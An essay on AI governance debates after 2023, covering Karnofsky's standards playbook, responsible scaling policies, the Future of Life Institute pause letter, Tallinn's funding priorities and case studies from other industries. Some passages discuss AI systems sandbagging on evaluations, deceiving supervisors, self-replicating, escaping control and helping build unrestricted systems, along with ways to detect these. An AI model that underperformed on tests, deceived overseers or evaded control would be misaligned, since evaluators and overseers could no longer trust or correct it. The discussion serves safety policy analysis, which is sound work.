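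The security condition is also easier to check than the alignment condition. Security firms have long experience of trying to break into companies, and a failed defence is easy to recognise. No comparable test existed for alignment, so the example requires a public argument instead, but it does not specify who may reject a bad one. Unless an outside reviewer had that power, a company could publish a weak case, ignore the comments and claim to have met the standard.

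### From a weak pledge to enforcement abroad

In Karnofsky's modest scenario, several leading companies declare that they will abide by a standard like this one. Some may be sincere, while others may expect regulation and want experience with a version they can accept, or may just want good publicity. Once several have signed, more follow, as in the adoption cascade of his earlier essays, and campaigners add to the pressure. He thought it might resemble how pledges on farm animal welfare had spread among companies.

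Karnofsky assumed that the standard would be weak even then. A company could choose a lenient auditor, break the spirit of the rules, or drop the standard altogether as long as it said so. He still expected major benefits, because a company that trained or released a system it could not show to be safe would risk bad publicity and unhappy employees. It might therefore do its best with less capable systems for a while and put more of its leaders' effort into safety. He contrasted an executive who says "we have a big safety team, what more do you want?" with one who asks where the company stands on alignment and demands better progress.

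His ambitious scenario starts the same way. A handful of companies regulate themselves, which creates a profession of people who write standards, design evaluations and carry out audits. When a government decides to regulate AI, it hires from this group and copies its methods. Karnofsky had the impression that governments usually prefer to take over something that already works. The law might give approved auditors wide discretion to declare a system unsafe, which would make the rules harder to game. The United States, perhaps with other governments, then enforces the rules on the rest of the world, using methods that range from threatened sanctions to cyberwarfare or worse.

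Building a dangerous AI system would still be possible at this point, but it would be difficult and risky. Companies would invest more in alignment, and if that produced little, limited systems might at least become commercially attractive. The first human-level systems might then be safe enough to work on better standards and better ways of enforcing them.

In December 2022 he had described governments writing the principles into treaties, but the playbook replaced agreement between states with pressure from the strongest one. He called it a common misconception that international standards were hopeless because treaties were so hard to get, since the United States had a record of enforcing its wishes on other countries without treaties or permission. The United States does have that record, but it has been much more successful against weak countries than strong ones. The states most likely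 to build advanced AI are also among those best able to resist sanctions or retaliate against an attack.

The scenario also begins the government's part with "when the government decides to regulate AI", but doesn't explain what would make it decide. In the interview, Karnofsky said that his long-term hopes involved legislation and that better evidence of danger would make more of it possible, but that nobody should count on it to be well designed, fast or soon. Many people in effective altruism expected governments to act, but he would have bet against that in the short run. If he was right, voluntary pledges would have to hold for some time without legal backing.

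### Weak standards and careless rivals

Critics commonly said that companies could game any standard that had a realistic chance of adoption. Karnofsky largely agreed but replied that such standards can still change behaviour a lot. His reply is convincing for some purposes. For example, a company that must publish its reasons for thinking a system is safe must have someone write them, and that person may notice a problem. The reply is less convincing for the final decision about a system that is both dangerous and very profitable, because the company then has the strongest reason to look for a loophole.

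In the interview, he said he was more worried by the objection that standards would slow down careful developers and let careless ones overtake them. Wiblin, the host, named Meta, whose AI research Yann LeCun then led, as a company that seemed unlikely to sign up. Karnofsky said that not every company had to join from the start. Others might join under pressure from their peers or, later, from the law. Even if they never did and the leading companies eventually had to drop the standard, the leading companies would still have had a strong commercial reason to work on safety for a few years.

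How much harm the careless could do in the meantime depends on how quickly they catch up. In a footnote, Karnofsky quoted a comment from Shulman on this point and called it reasonable. Shulman wrote that campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had cut the use of both by more than half, but the countries that kept planting the crops did not grow all the world's food within a few years. AI is different because effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements, was growing fourfold or more each year.

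Suppose that a standard stops the leading developer at its present level, while a defector with a fraction *f* of its resources carries on. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the defector will have *f* × *g*^*t* times the leader's present amount after *t* years. It catches up when this product reaches 1, so the delay in years is

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*).

For a defector with a sixteenth of the leader's resources and fourfold growth, this is ln(16)/ln(4), or two years. Other cases show how much the growth rate matters:

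| Yearly growth | Defector has 1/2 of the leader's resources | 1/16 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent, as in a mature industry | 23 years | 94 years | 156 years |
| Fourfold | 6 months | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 4 months | 1.2 years | 2 years |

A campaign that halves a developer's resources would set it back by a generation in a slowly growing industry, but by only six months in AI. Halving them again would add only another six months. To delay a defector by five years at fourfold annual growth, a standard would have to hold it to about a thousandth of the leader's resources. Shulman expected growth to speed up as AI became more advanced, which would shorten all these delays.

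The formula assumes that the defector's growth rate stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. A standard that scared off investors, or made advanced chips hard to buy, would reduce the growth rate as well as the starting point. If compute only doubled each year, the defector that started with a sixteenth would need four years instead of two. Controls on chips and money may therefore strengthen a standard more than a one-off loss of staff or customers would.

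Shulman still saw value in delay. He thought regulation would mostly provide time for a better solution, such as reliable alignment or a way to read an AI system's thoughts, and that an extra three, six or 12 months might be enough to get one working. This fits the rest of Karnofsky's picture, in which only months might separate human-level AI from something far more capable. Six months with 8,000 copies of a safe human-level system would provide 4,000 years of research. Six months in 2023 would have provided much less, because there were few researchers and all were human.

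The value of a delay thus depends on when it occurs. This favours a standard like Karnofsky's example, which lets developers continue until a system shows a dangerous ability and then requires them to stop. When a reader asked what else might slow the race between companies, Karnofsky replied that it did not seem feasible for the world to clamp down on AI development unconditionally. He preferred to demand that developers stop unless their systems were demonstrably safe.

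In the interview, Karnofsky suggested one more protection for careful companies. The standard could let a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it could show that someone else was about to do the same, or even that a rival was within an order of magnitude, with about a tenth of the resources the company's own system used. Wiblin objected that the most reckless developer would then set the pace for everyone. Karnofsky accepted that the looser version might speed things up a little, but asked what the alternative was.

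Shulman's arithmetic suggests that the looser version could sacrifice a lot of delay. At fourfold annual growth, a rival with a tenth of the leader's resources is about 20 months behind, so a company that used the exception would give up 20 months of possible delay. Against a rival with half its resources, the exception would apply from the first day. Under the stricter version, a company must wait until a rival has caught up, so the careful company loses its lead but the standard keeps all the delay it can provide.

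### Deciding what to test

The example standard needs a test that detects danger at the right moment, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that such tests had turned out to be really hard to design. He had been advising ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that Beth Barnes led under Christiano and that later became METR. The team had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make copies of itself in the outside world and had concluded that, as far as they could tell, it could not. They had not yet tried fine-tuning, a cheap extra round of training on the tasks that a system fails. Anyone who stole GPT-4 could fine-tune it, so the team's result left open what the system could do after more training.

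Outside auditors face a related problem, because a system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they give it, and its developer usually knows far more about this than an auditor does. The developer may also have many versions and features that are hard to share together. An auditor who works with one version for a few weeks may miss an ability that a customer later discovers with a better tool.

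The rule against training a significantly larger system depends on what counts as larger. Developers can improve a system with more computing power, but also with better algorithms, longer inputs, more specialised training or better instructions. Without a single measure of size, it is hard to specify when a company must test again. If computing power is the only measure, a company could make a much more dangerous system without reaching the threshold for new tests.

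Because of these difficulties, Karnofsky no longer thought the field was ready for a standard that specified exactly what companies must do, as the farm animal standards did. It might have to begin by asking each company to propose its own tests and explain how it would know when further growth had become too dangerous. This was more practical than the example in the playbook, but it let companies write the first draft of the rules meant to restrain them. Karnofsky remained interested in starting quickly with imperfect rules. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that early release and iteration might be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace.

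He divided the tests into two kinds. Capability evaluations ask whether an AI system could do something dangerous if a person wanted it to, while alignment evaluations ask whether it does what its designers want. He counted it as an alignment failure when users trick a chatbot into giving advice that its designers worked hard to block.

Karnofsky worried most about capabilities that stop evaluators from knowing what else a system can do, which he called "meta-dangerous". One is replication, and another is the ability to guide a user through building a second AI system without the restrictions of the first. A system that always refuses to design a biological weapon might still help someone build another system that would not refuse. A third is sandbagging, in which a system recognises a test and pretends to be less capable than it is. Karnofsky thought a system became truly dangerous when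 it combined a directly harmful ability with one of these. He believed no system available in July 2023 had reached that point, but said he did not know this for sure.

Wiblin suggested that testing might only select for the systems that were best at fooling the testers. Karnofsky guessed that some systems would show clearly dangerous abilities before any could hide them reliably, since a system can be dangerous well before it is a skilled liar. He hoped people would then expect developers to prove that their systems were not hiding abilities during tests.

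He also proposed looking for sandbagging directly by giving the same test to a series of larger and larger systems and checking for a break in the trend. If the first three scored 20, 35 and 50 per cent and the fourth scored 30, the fourth might have become capable enough to underperform on purpose. He thought it would be very hard for a series of systems to fake smooth progress. But the method needs a fairly long series of systems with similar training, and a developer that changes its training methods with each generation may see breaks for reasons other than sandbagging.

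Even with good tests, companies would need a reason to care about the results. Karnofsky's example was the American drug industry. Much of large drug companies' skill is in running trials and documenting safety, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not let them sell a drug otherwise. He thought that the FDA was sometimes far too cautious, including during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that housing rules often went too far, but that AI had no such framework and needed some middle ground. The comparison supports his claim that a strict standard would change how companies make money. It is weaker evidence about a voluntary standard, because the FDA can keep a product off the market, while the companies in his modest scenario could abandon their pledge whenever they liked.

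### What readers disputed

One reader who commented on the playbook argued that rules should apply to the release of AI systems and leave research and training alone. The reader said that nearly all the computing power in training went into predicting text, a stage when a system has no opportunity to act, and that an escaped system would need so much hardware to run that people could probably track it down. Karnofsky replied that someone could turn a well-trained system into a capable agent with little extra work, and that thieves could steal it before its release. He liked the point about hardware but saw no sign that anyone was preparing to track escaped systems. Both thought that companies would need stricter security as their systems improved, so they disagreed mostly about the part of the example standard that restricts training.

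The same reader doubted that AI systems would soon be able to deceive people reliably. In many areas of computing, making a program reliable takes little extra computation. If a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, running it a hundred times and taking the majority answer gives an error less than once in 1,000. By contrast, the error rates of neural networks had fallen slowly as developers used more computing power. If errors fall with the square root of computing power, for example, cutting them from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes 2,500 times as much. A system trying to deceive its supervisors without ever slipping would therefore have to use a noticeable amount of effort.

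Karnofsky answered that people are unreliable too, but some still manage to go undercover or organise coups because they take much more care when the stakes are high. The reader expected developers to let AI systems vary their effort similarly. Many systems now do, which makes the reader's argument less reassuring than it was in 2023. Extra effort may still leave traces that evaluators can find, however.

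Another reader worried that AI might advance technology much faster than it improved human judgement, so that people would make grave mistakes even with AI systems that followed instructions. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern. He had focused on misalignment because his readers did, and he thought that adapted versions of the four kinds of work could help with the wider problem.

The sharpest criticism concerned the careful company. One reader argued that such a company cannot attract the investors and staff it needs while loudly calling for AI development to slow down, so it will end up opposing any rule that would slow development substantially. The reader roughly estimated that competition from Anthropic had already brought transformative AI three to five months closer. On Shulman's figures, a standard that halved a defector's resources would gain slightly more time than that.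 Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, replied that launching a product some months earlier does not bring transformative AI closer by the same amount. He added that he had been more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and remained ambivalent. He also pointed out that large companies have often supported regulation that slowed their own industry.

The reader instead wanted an openly hostile public campaign against the AI companies, modeled on those of the animal-rights activist Henry Spira, until the companies knew what they were doing on alignment. Karnofsky thought such a campaign could do some good, mainly by creating the political will for standards and monitoring.

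## What other funders proposed, and the dispute over a pause

Eleven weeks before Karnofsky's playbook appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies and makes grants, asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted the safety rules written during this pause, whereas Karnofsky wanted developers to stop once a system showed a dangerous ability that they could not contain. Two other funders, the FTX Future Fund and the investor Jaan Tallinn, had their own ideas about what to fund.

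On paper, the FTX Future Fund had the most to spend. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Their interests included the safe development of AI. They published a long list of project ideas and, according to *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022), offered $5,000 for any outside suggestion they liked enough to add. Such a list can attract grantees without settling who would enforce a standard or when a developer should stop. The fund most wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Testing AI systems was then the work of a few small teams, so it did not fit that preference. The fund closed with FTX in November 2022, before it had to choose between a pause and conditional standards.

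### Tallinn's six priorities

Tallinn co-founded Skype and invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. In a 2024 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he went through six priorities that he had published on his website:

1. **Data-centre certification.** Developers would train the most advanced systems only in data centres with certain guaranteed properties, ideally ones built into the hardware.
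2. **Speed limits.** Rules would cap how fast a finished system can run.
3. **Liability laws.** The cost of any harm would fall on whoever could most easily have fixed the problem.
4. **Labelling.** Nobody should be able to confuse the output of an AI system with a person's work.
5. **Veto committees.** Tallinn described this only as a more complicated idea about governance.
6. **Global off-switches.** People would keep some way to shut systems down if things went badly wrong.

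The speed limits were meant to address Tallinn's concern that AI systems might one day run a million times faster than people, not to limit training runs. A system that fast would do more than 11 days of human thinking in one second, and nobody could supervise it step by step.

Tallinn's certificates would apply to the building where training happens, while Karnofsky's standard applied to what a trained system can do. Tallinn thought governments had plenty of experience regulating how people use a technology, but that nobody could offer guarantees about the months of training beforehand. Some of the training text might prompt a system to simulate an agent that tries to break into other computers, and a test on the finished system would then come too late. He called this pure speculation, but thought nobody had ruled it out. One of the playbook's readers had argued that a system has no opportunity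 to act while it is learning to predict text.

Tallinn borrowed the off-switch from synthetic biology, where scientists can make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. AI chips would similarly depend on a supply of digitally signed tokens. A secure part of each chip would check for the tokens and turn off the rest of the chip when they stopped arriving. A regulator normally has to act to stop something, but under this scheme the chips would stop unless someone kept issuing tokens. Whoever issued them would therefore have great power over every AI company, and Tallinn did not say who that should be. He admitted that the idea was only a high-level sketch.

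Tallinn also supported dangerous-capability evaluations, though they were not among the six. He knew critics dismissed the evaluations as a way for companies to look safer than they were, but still thought it better to have them. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) includes $1,846,000 for ARC Evals, the team Karnofsky had been advising. Tallinn therefore funded the tests that Karnofsky's plan needed, but put more emphasis on controls that would work even if the tests failed.

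Much of Tallinn's giving went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for a few donors. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as joint funders of a round in the first half of 2023. Six evaluators each estimated how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, an estimate that usually falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then simulated many ways of dividing the money. In the second round that year, the funders also set how far they would defer to each evaluator and made some final adjustments. The fund reports that this round totalled $21.29 million, including $9.62 million from a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. Funders published their priorities, but an evaluator who disagreed with one could still send money elsewhere. Tallinn's six points are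 therefore a better guide to the policies he wanted than to his grants.

Hsu asked whether Tallinn, as an early investor in Anthropic, had ever told its chief executive to stop. Tallinn said he hadn't tried, because it wouldn't work. He invested to have a voice in AI companies and to displace investors who did not care about the danger, and he kept his stakes small to avoid speeding the companies up. Yet he called frontier experiments "completely reckless". If a sympathetic shareholder saw no point in asking one of the more cautious companies to stop, a voluntary industry-wide pause was very unlikely.

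### The six-month letter

Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk, Apple, Steve Wozniak, over 1100 sign open letter* (2023). The institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

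During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that sets a higher standard than anything in the playbook. The letter gave a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. Three weeks later, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute described the pause as lasting until such protocols were in place. That could have taken years, because nobody knew how to write them.

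The letter also did not define "more powerful", just as Karnofsky's example standard did not define "significantly larger". The obvious measure was the computing power used in training. According to an estimate in the policy paper, GPT-4 had used about eight times as much as the next closest model. At the fourfold annual growth that Shulman described, a developer at the next closest model's level would need 18 months to reach GPT-4's. The pause might therefore have stopped OpenAI at once and expired before it affected most of the others, although a rich company could have closed the gap faster by spending more. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that the request was narrow and did not cover most AI research or products already on sale.

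The policy paper was meant to be useful whether or not anyone paused. It has seven recommendations, and four of them would have given governments the kind of control that Karnofsky expected to come only at the end of his route:

- **Audits.** Accredited outside auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose systems before their release. The developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose those that remained.
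- **Computing power.** A developer would need a full risk assessment before it could use large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and chips would carry software that alerted regulators to unauthorised training runs.
- **Agencies.** Each country would set up an AI agency able to decide which systems it covered, demand impact assessments and enforce its decisions.
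- **Liability.** Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

The institute criticised the voluntary framework of NIST, the American standards agency, for letting an organisation "accept" a risk that fell on other people. That is a fair criticism of any standard without an enforcer, including the weak company pledges in Karnofsky's modest scenario. But the institute relied just as heavily on governments that had not yet acted, and it admitted that its recommendations might take longer than six months to carry out. Strict liability can make a company pay for an accident, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no working courts.

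| Funder | Main checks on developers | Who enforces them | When development stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, in Karnofsky's essays | Tests for dangerous abilities, with audits | Companies at first, governments later | When a system shows a dangerous ability and the developer lacks adequate protections |
| Tallinn | Certified data centres and controls on chips | Mainly governments and whoever controls the chips | When someone uses the off-switch |
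| Future of Life Institute | Compulsory audits and monitoring of computing power | National agencies | At once, for systems beyond GPT-4 |

No laboratory announced a pause in response. On 30 May 2023, in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), the institute wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Later that year, according to *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), it produced a Safety Standards Policy shortly before the summit, a framework meant to combine regulation with specific safety standards. Another group, the Existential Risk Observatory, listed a pause first in *AI Policy Proposals* (2023), followed by licensing, compulsory evaluations, outside audits and tracking of AI hardware. Most people who wanted a pause also wanted standards, but they disagreed with Karnofsky about what developers should be allowed to do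 until good standards existed.

### The case against conditions

By the autumn of 2023 the argument had a specific target, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). This is a company's own published rule that links what its systems can do to the safeguards it must have. The case for a pause and against relying on RSPs goes like this:

1. Nobody, including the developers, can reliably predict or control the most powerful systems.
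2. Developers should therefore have to show that a more powerful system will be safe before they train it.
3. Under an RSP, a company carries on until one of its tests finds a dangerous ability. If the test misses the ability, training continues, and the policy makes this look responsible.
4. The company writes the conditions and can rewrite them when they become expensive.
5. Legislators may mistake the company's rules for a solution and either do nothing or copy them into law.
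6. Developers should therefore stop now, and restart only under rules that someone else has written.

The fourth step was a prediction in 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The third step is weaker against the stricter pledge that Karnofsky described in February 2023, which would amount to a pause if no company could show that its system was safe.

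### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered in October 2023 in *We're Not Ready*, after several months helping to get RSPs adopted. He agreed with much of the case for a pause. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 per cent if people developed it soon and on something like the current path. He saw a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within a few years, and thought the world could not be ready by then. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause backed by regulation.

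His ideal pause was far stricter than the one in the open letter. It would cover all work on making general AI systems more capable, the production of the most useful chips, and research into better algorithms. Developers could take another small step only once it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then pause again. He thought this process might plausibly last decades.

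He had come to this view only recently. One reason was that researchers could already learn a great deal from existing systems, so they had less need of bigger ones. The other was that it was hard to rule out that a slightly larger system, or a better way of using a current one, would be dangerous. The second reason is a problem for RSPs, because if thieves steal a system that has passed its tests, and someone later finds a way to make it more capable, the tests will have given false reassurance.

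Karnofsky did not campaign for a pause, because he expected the campaign to produce something worse, a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A badly written law might work as an honour system, with careful people leaving the field and careless ones racing ahead. Or a government might ban large training runs but leave chips and algorithms alone, allowing developers to make a sudden leap when the ban ended.

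Shulman's growth rate gives a rough idea of that leap. If effective computing power keeps growing fourfold a year during a ban, the first training run after a six-month ban could be twice as large as before, rising to 16 times after a two-year ban and about 1,000 times after a five-year ban. The six-month pause in the letter would have created little danger of this kind, but a long ban that covered only training runs could create a lot. These figures are probably too high, since part of the growth comes from companies spending more on training runs, which they would have less reason to do during a ban.

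He then judged two hypothetical cases. In the first, the United States passes a law, with broad public support, against training runs larger than those behind the best current systems, to last until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risk. He thought, with very low confidence, that this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, none abroad and no limits on chips or algorithms. In the second, a pause is imposed by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president will cancel it. He thought this would be bad. The first case is also a partial pause, with most of the gaps he had warned about. Public support and the signal that a lasting law would send to other countries seem to have made the difference for him.

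He also argued that RSPs could win broad support. Some people thought the danger was far-fetched, some thought developers would solve the problems in time, and others cared more that the United States stayed ahead of its rivals. He thought all of them could accept a promise to stop under certain conditions, since those who expected no danger would also expect the conditions never to arise. Once people had agreed that some discovery would justify a pause, they could argue about which one. RSPs would also let someone make a first attempt at rules that were hard to design, and learn from its faults before governments acted.

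He wrote that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He accepted that governments might treat RSPs as enough, but thought the risk was low. He expected politicians to treat the companies' rules as a minimum if tough laws had strong political support, and thought rules with conditional pauses were better than nothing if support was weak. This leaves out a case that worried supporters of a pause, in which a respectable voluntary standard could persuade an undecided legislature that a law can wait.

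### Where the two sides differ on the facts

Karnofsky and the supporters of a pause largely agreed on how dangerous AI was and disagreed mostly about politics. One reader of his essay pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause, and argued that moral condemnation could shut the industry down without any law. Another replied that the public might support a halt to larger training runs but not to better chips. This reader thought that stopping chip development for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, causing heavy job losses and a fall in the stock market. Surveys are weak evidence here because pollsters ask whether people like a pause but seldom ask what they would give up for one. Karnofsky thought that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause, partly to find out how far the public would go.

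They also differed over whether a pause that did not stop every developer would be better than none. If Karnofsky was right about careful developers dropping out, such a pause could leave AI development to less careful ones. If most of the danger came from the few companies already in the lead, stopping them would help even if others carried on. In 2023 there was good evidence that only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, which favours the supporters of a pause in the short term. On Shulman's figures, this would remain true for a few years at most.

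The remaining question was whether tests would give enough warning, and Karnofsky's doubts about stolen systems and later improvements suggest he was not confident that they would. He favoured RSPs because he thought more people would agree to them, though by his own account they were less safe than the pause he would have chosen.

### Positions by 2026

Tallinn's giving grew after 2023. He funded $51 million of grants in 2024, exceeding his commitment of $42 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon among the evaluators who helped allocate his money in 2025. Both help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process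 Grant Round Application Announcement*, the main 2026 round offered $14–28 million, with another $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter requested a six-month pause, but its September 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. By 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed the statement, over four times as many as had signed the letter. The institute also does some monitoring of its own. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which appears in its *Policy work*, seven experts assessed the safety practices of nine leading AI companies.

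## Paid case studies of standards in other industries

On 26 May 2023, in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) offered to pay people to study how other industries had written and enforced their standards. He thought it was very hard to design standards from first principles alone. Standards also usually take a long time to spread, and he hoped that AI could move faster by learning from industries that had spent decades on the process. He ran the project himself and recommended the payments to Open Philanthropy, which supplied the money.

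### The call and its results

He was hearing a lot of disagreement about AI standards, and most of his questions came from those arguments:

- Who should write and revise a standard? It could be an industry association, an independent nonprofit or someone else.
- How complex and expensive can a standard be before companies refuse to adopt it?
- Should outsiders test what companies claim? If so, who is independent of a company and still understands it well enough to judge?
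- Have voluntary standards influenced later regulation?

Each study was to describe how a standard began, how it works today, and whether it was created in anticipation of a risk or after a disaster. It was also to explain how auditors avoided being fooled and what happened to a company that stopped complying.

ISO alone maintained almost 25,000 standards, so Karnofsky narrowed the scope. He wanted "social-welfare-based" standards, which companies follow to protect the public, sometimes under pressure. Like Cihon, he distinguished these from standards that firms profit from anyway, such as those that make products compatible. He preferred standards for high-stakes fields, such as nuclear power or drugs, and for risks that take skill to assess, as in finance. He also looked for standards more complex than a checklist, such as those that require stronger protections when the evidence of danger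 is stronger. He especially welcomed case studies of failed standards and of private standards that had shaped later law.

Few industries meet all these conditions. Most of his high-stakes examples, such as drug approval, rely on government rules. Most of his voluntary examples concern farms, factories or the environment, where mistakes do less damage and inspectors can often see them.

The case studies paid at least $75 an hour, for up to 50 hours by default. Applicants did not need to be experts. They could read, interview people and use language models, though Karnofsky wanted citations to sources more reliable than the models. According to one model's output, the highest biosafety level for laboratories came from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, but an expert had told Karnofsky this was probably wrong. A reader then found that the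 conference had recommended four levels of containment much like today's and had heavily influenced the American government's guidelines for such research.

Asilomar is a good example of scientists restraining themselves before a government made rules, but such examples are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, which was not part of Karnofsky's project, found only six cases that resembled AI development. Governments usually formalized the rules afterwards. Self-governance was more likely when the field was small and when people expected the government to act if nobody else did.

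The call produced several dozen studies. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024), published on 20 June 2024, lists those Karnofsky had permission to share. He said he had found the studies informative and helpful. He had hoped to write up his reflections after reading them all, but postponed this without giving a new date. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

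The project was cheap. If 36 people each worked 50 hours at the minimum rate, their pay would have totaled $135,000, less than 0.02% of what Open Philanthropy gave away in a year. Some researchers worked unpaid, and others may have earned more than the minimum.

### Farm animals

Karnofsky did the first study himself, after a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on farm animal welfare. Several animal welfare standards compete. Some reflect what the industry already does, and nearly every company meets them. Others, maintained by independent nonprofits, are stricter and have fewer members. People who revise a standard usually try to keep about the same number of participants, so the first version can determine how strict the standard will be for years. This is a reason for caution about Karnofsky's wish to start quickly with imperfect rules. If the first AI standard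 is lenient enough for every leading company to sign, later versions may stay lenient too, although someone could still start a stricter rival.

Bollard believed that activists, including protesters who take no part in writing standards, had done a lot to bring about the previous decade's large wave of companies agreeing to higher welfare standards. This supports the reader of the playbook who wanted a hostile campaign against AI companies, though Bollard's job was to fund animal advocates, so he had reason to think well of their methods. Companies also faced pressure from other sources. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard* (2017), the notes of an earlier talk about the movement's history, also covers ballot measures and lobbying for new laws.

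He also told Karnofsky that companies have reasons to comply with standards even if nobody audits them. Customers and investors rely on a company's claim to meet a standard, so if a whistleblower or undercover investigator shows that the claim is false, the company may have committed consumer fraud or securities fraud. This works well when the facts are plain, such as whether hens live in cages or whether an AI company tested a system before release. If the AI company claims that its tests were adequate, a court would have to weigh competing expert opinions.

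The threat of a fraud case also does little to make companies keep promises about the future. A company that pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year, and later openly withdraws the pledge, has probably not lied to anyone. Karnofsky's summary of the study gives no figures for how many companies met their deadlines. It is therefore better evidence that campaigns can obtain pledges than that companies honour them, and the adoption cascade depends on both. Karnofsky also warned that farm standards are easy to verify and that AI standards might not be.

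### Banks

*Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study that Open Philanthropy paid for, covers the history of the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital a bank must hold. One researcher spent about six weeks on it. Capital is roughly the money a bank's owners would lose before its depositors lost anything. Under the first accord, in 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets after adjusting for risk. It needed $8 million for $100 million in loans to ordinary companies, but only $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which counted at half weight.

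The rules grew out of the 1974 collapse of the German bank Herstatt, which failed after losing bets on the dollar. American banks that had sold it Deutschmarks never received their dollars. Central banks from a group of leading economies then formed the Basel Committee, which began with general principles for supervision. Agreement on a capital standard took another 14 years and came largely because the United States pressed for one, partly out of fear that laxer capital rules made Japanese banks more profitable. This is good evidence for the playbook's claim that a powerful country can spread a standard without a treaty.

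The Basel Committee cannot punish anyone. Its 45 members, from 28 jurisdictions, agree to adopt its accords and usually put them into national law, and each state enforces its own version. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the accords to some degree. Regulators wrote these rules for an industry they already controlled, so the case is much more useful for understanding agreements between states than company pledges.

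The first accord was too simple to limit risk effectively. A second followed in 2004 but did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–09, after which the Committee wrote a third. In a 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Committee, the speaker said that banks now held much more and better capital and had come through the pandemic and the banking turmoil of 2023. Governments and central banks gave them sizeable support during those shocks, so it is hard to tell how much the rules helped.

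In December 2025, fifteen years after the third accord, countries had still not finished carrying it out, and another speaker, also in a text from the BIS, urged them to "just get it done". Christie's *Basel Under Siege* describes European bankers asking for delay because American deregulation might put them at a disadvantage, while American bankers asked for relief so that Europeans would not outdo them. Britain had already postponed one major element. AI companies have the same kind of reason to resist a standard, and half a century of cooperation between regulators did not remove that reason in banking.

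The researcher drew fairly discouraging lessons for AI. Bankers and regulators agreed on what a banking crisis was, and they had lived through several. Without numerous similar early warnings, a Basel-like standard for AI would probably do worse. Banking standards also do not have to deal with malicious people as AI standards might. The researcher did not want to prioritize such international standards before much more work on consensus, and warned against relying on standards to delay AI, because consensus takes so long. Voluntary standards still seemed very useful, mainly because they would create the staff, agenda and infrastructure that later standards would need. These lessons support the playbook's modest scenario much more than its ambitious one.

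### Bond ratings

Karnofsky's example of a failure was credit ratings for bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a rating is an outside firm's judgement of how likely the borrower is to repay. Rating firms are finance's closest equivalent to third-party evaluators of AI.

Credit ratings also became part of the law, as Karnofsky hoped AI standards would. They began as a private service sold to investors. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, from the 1930s American regulators limited banks' bond holdings to those that a few agencies rated highly. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings to set capital requirements for securities dealers. These rules gave private ratings legal force, and borrowers needed good ones.

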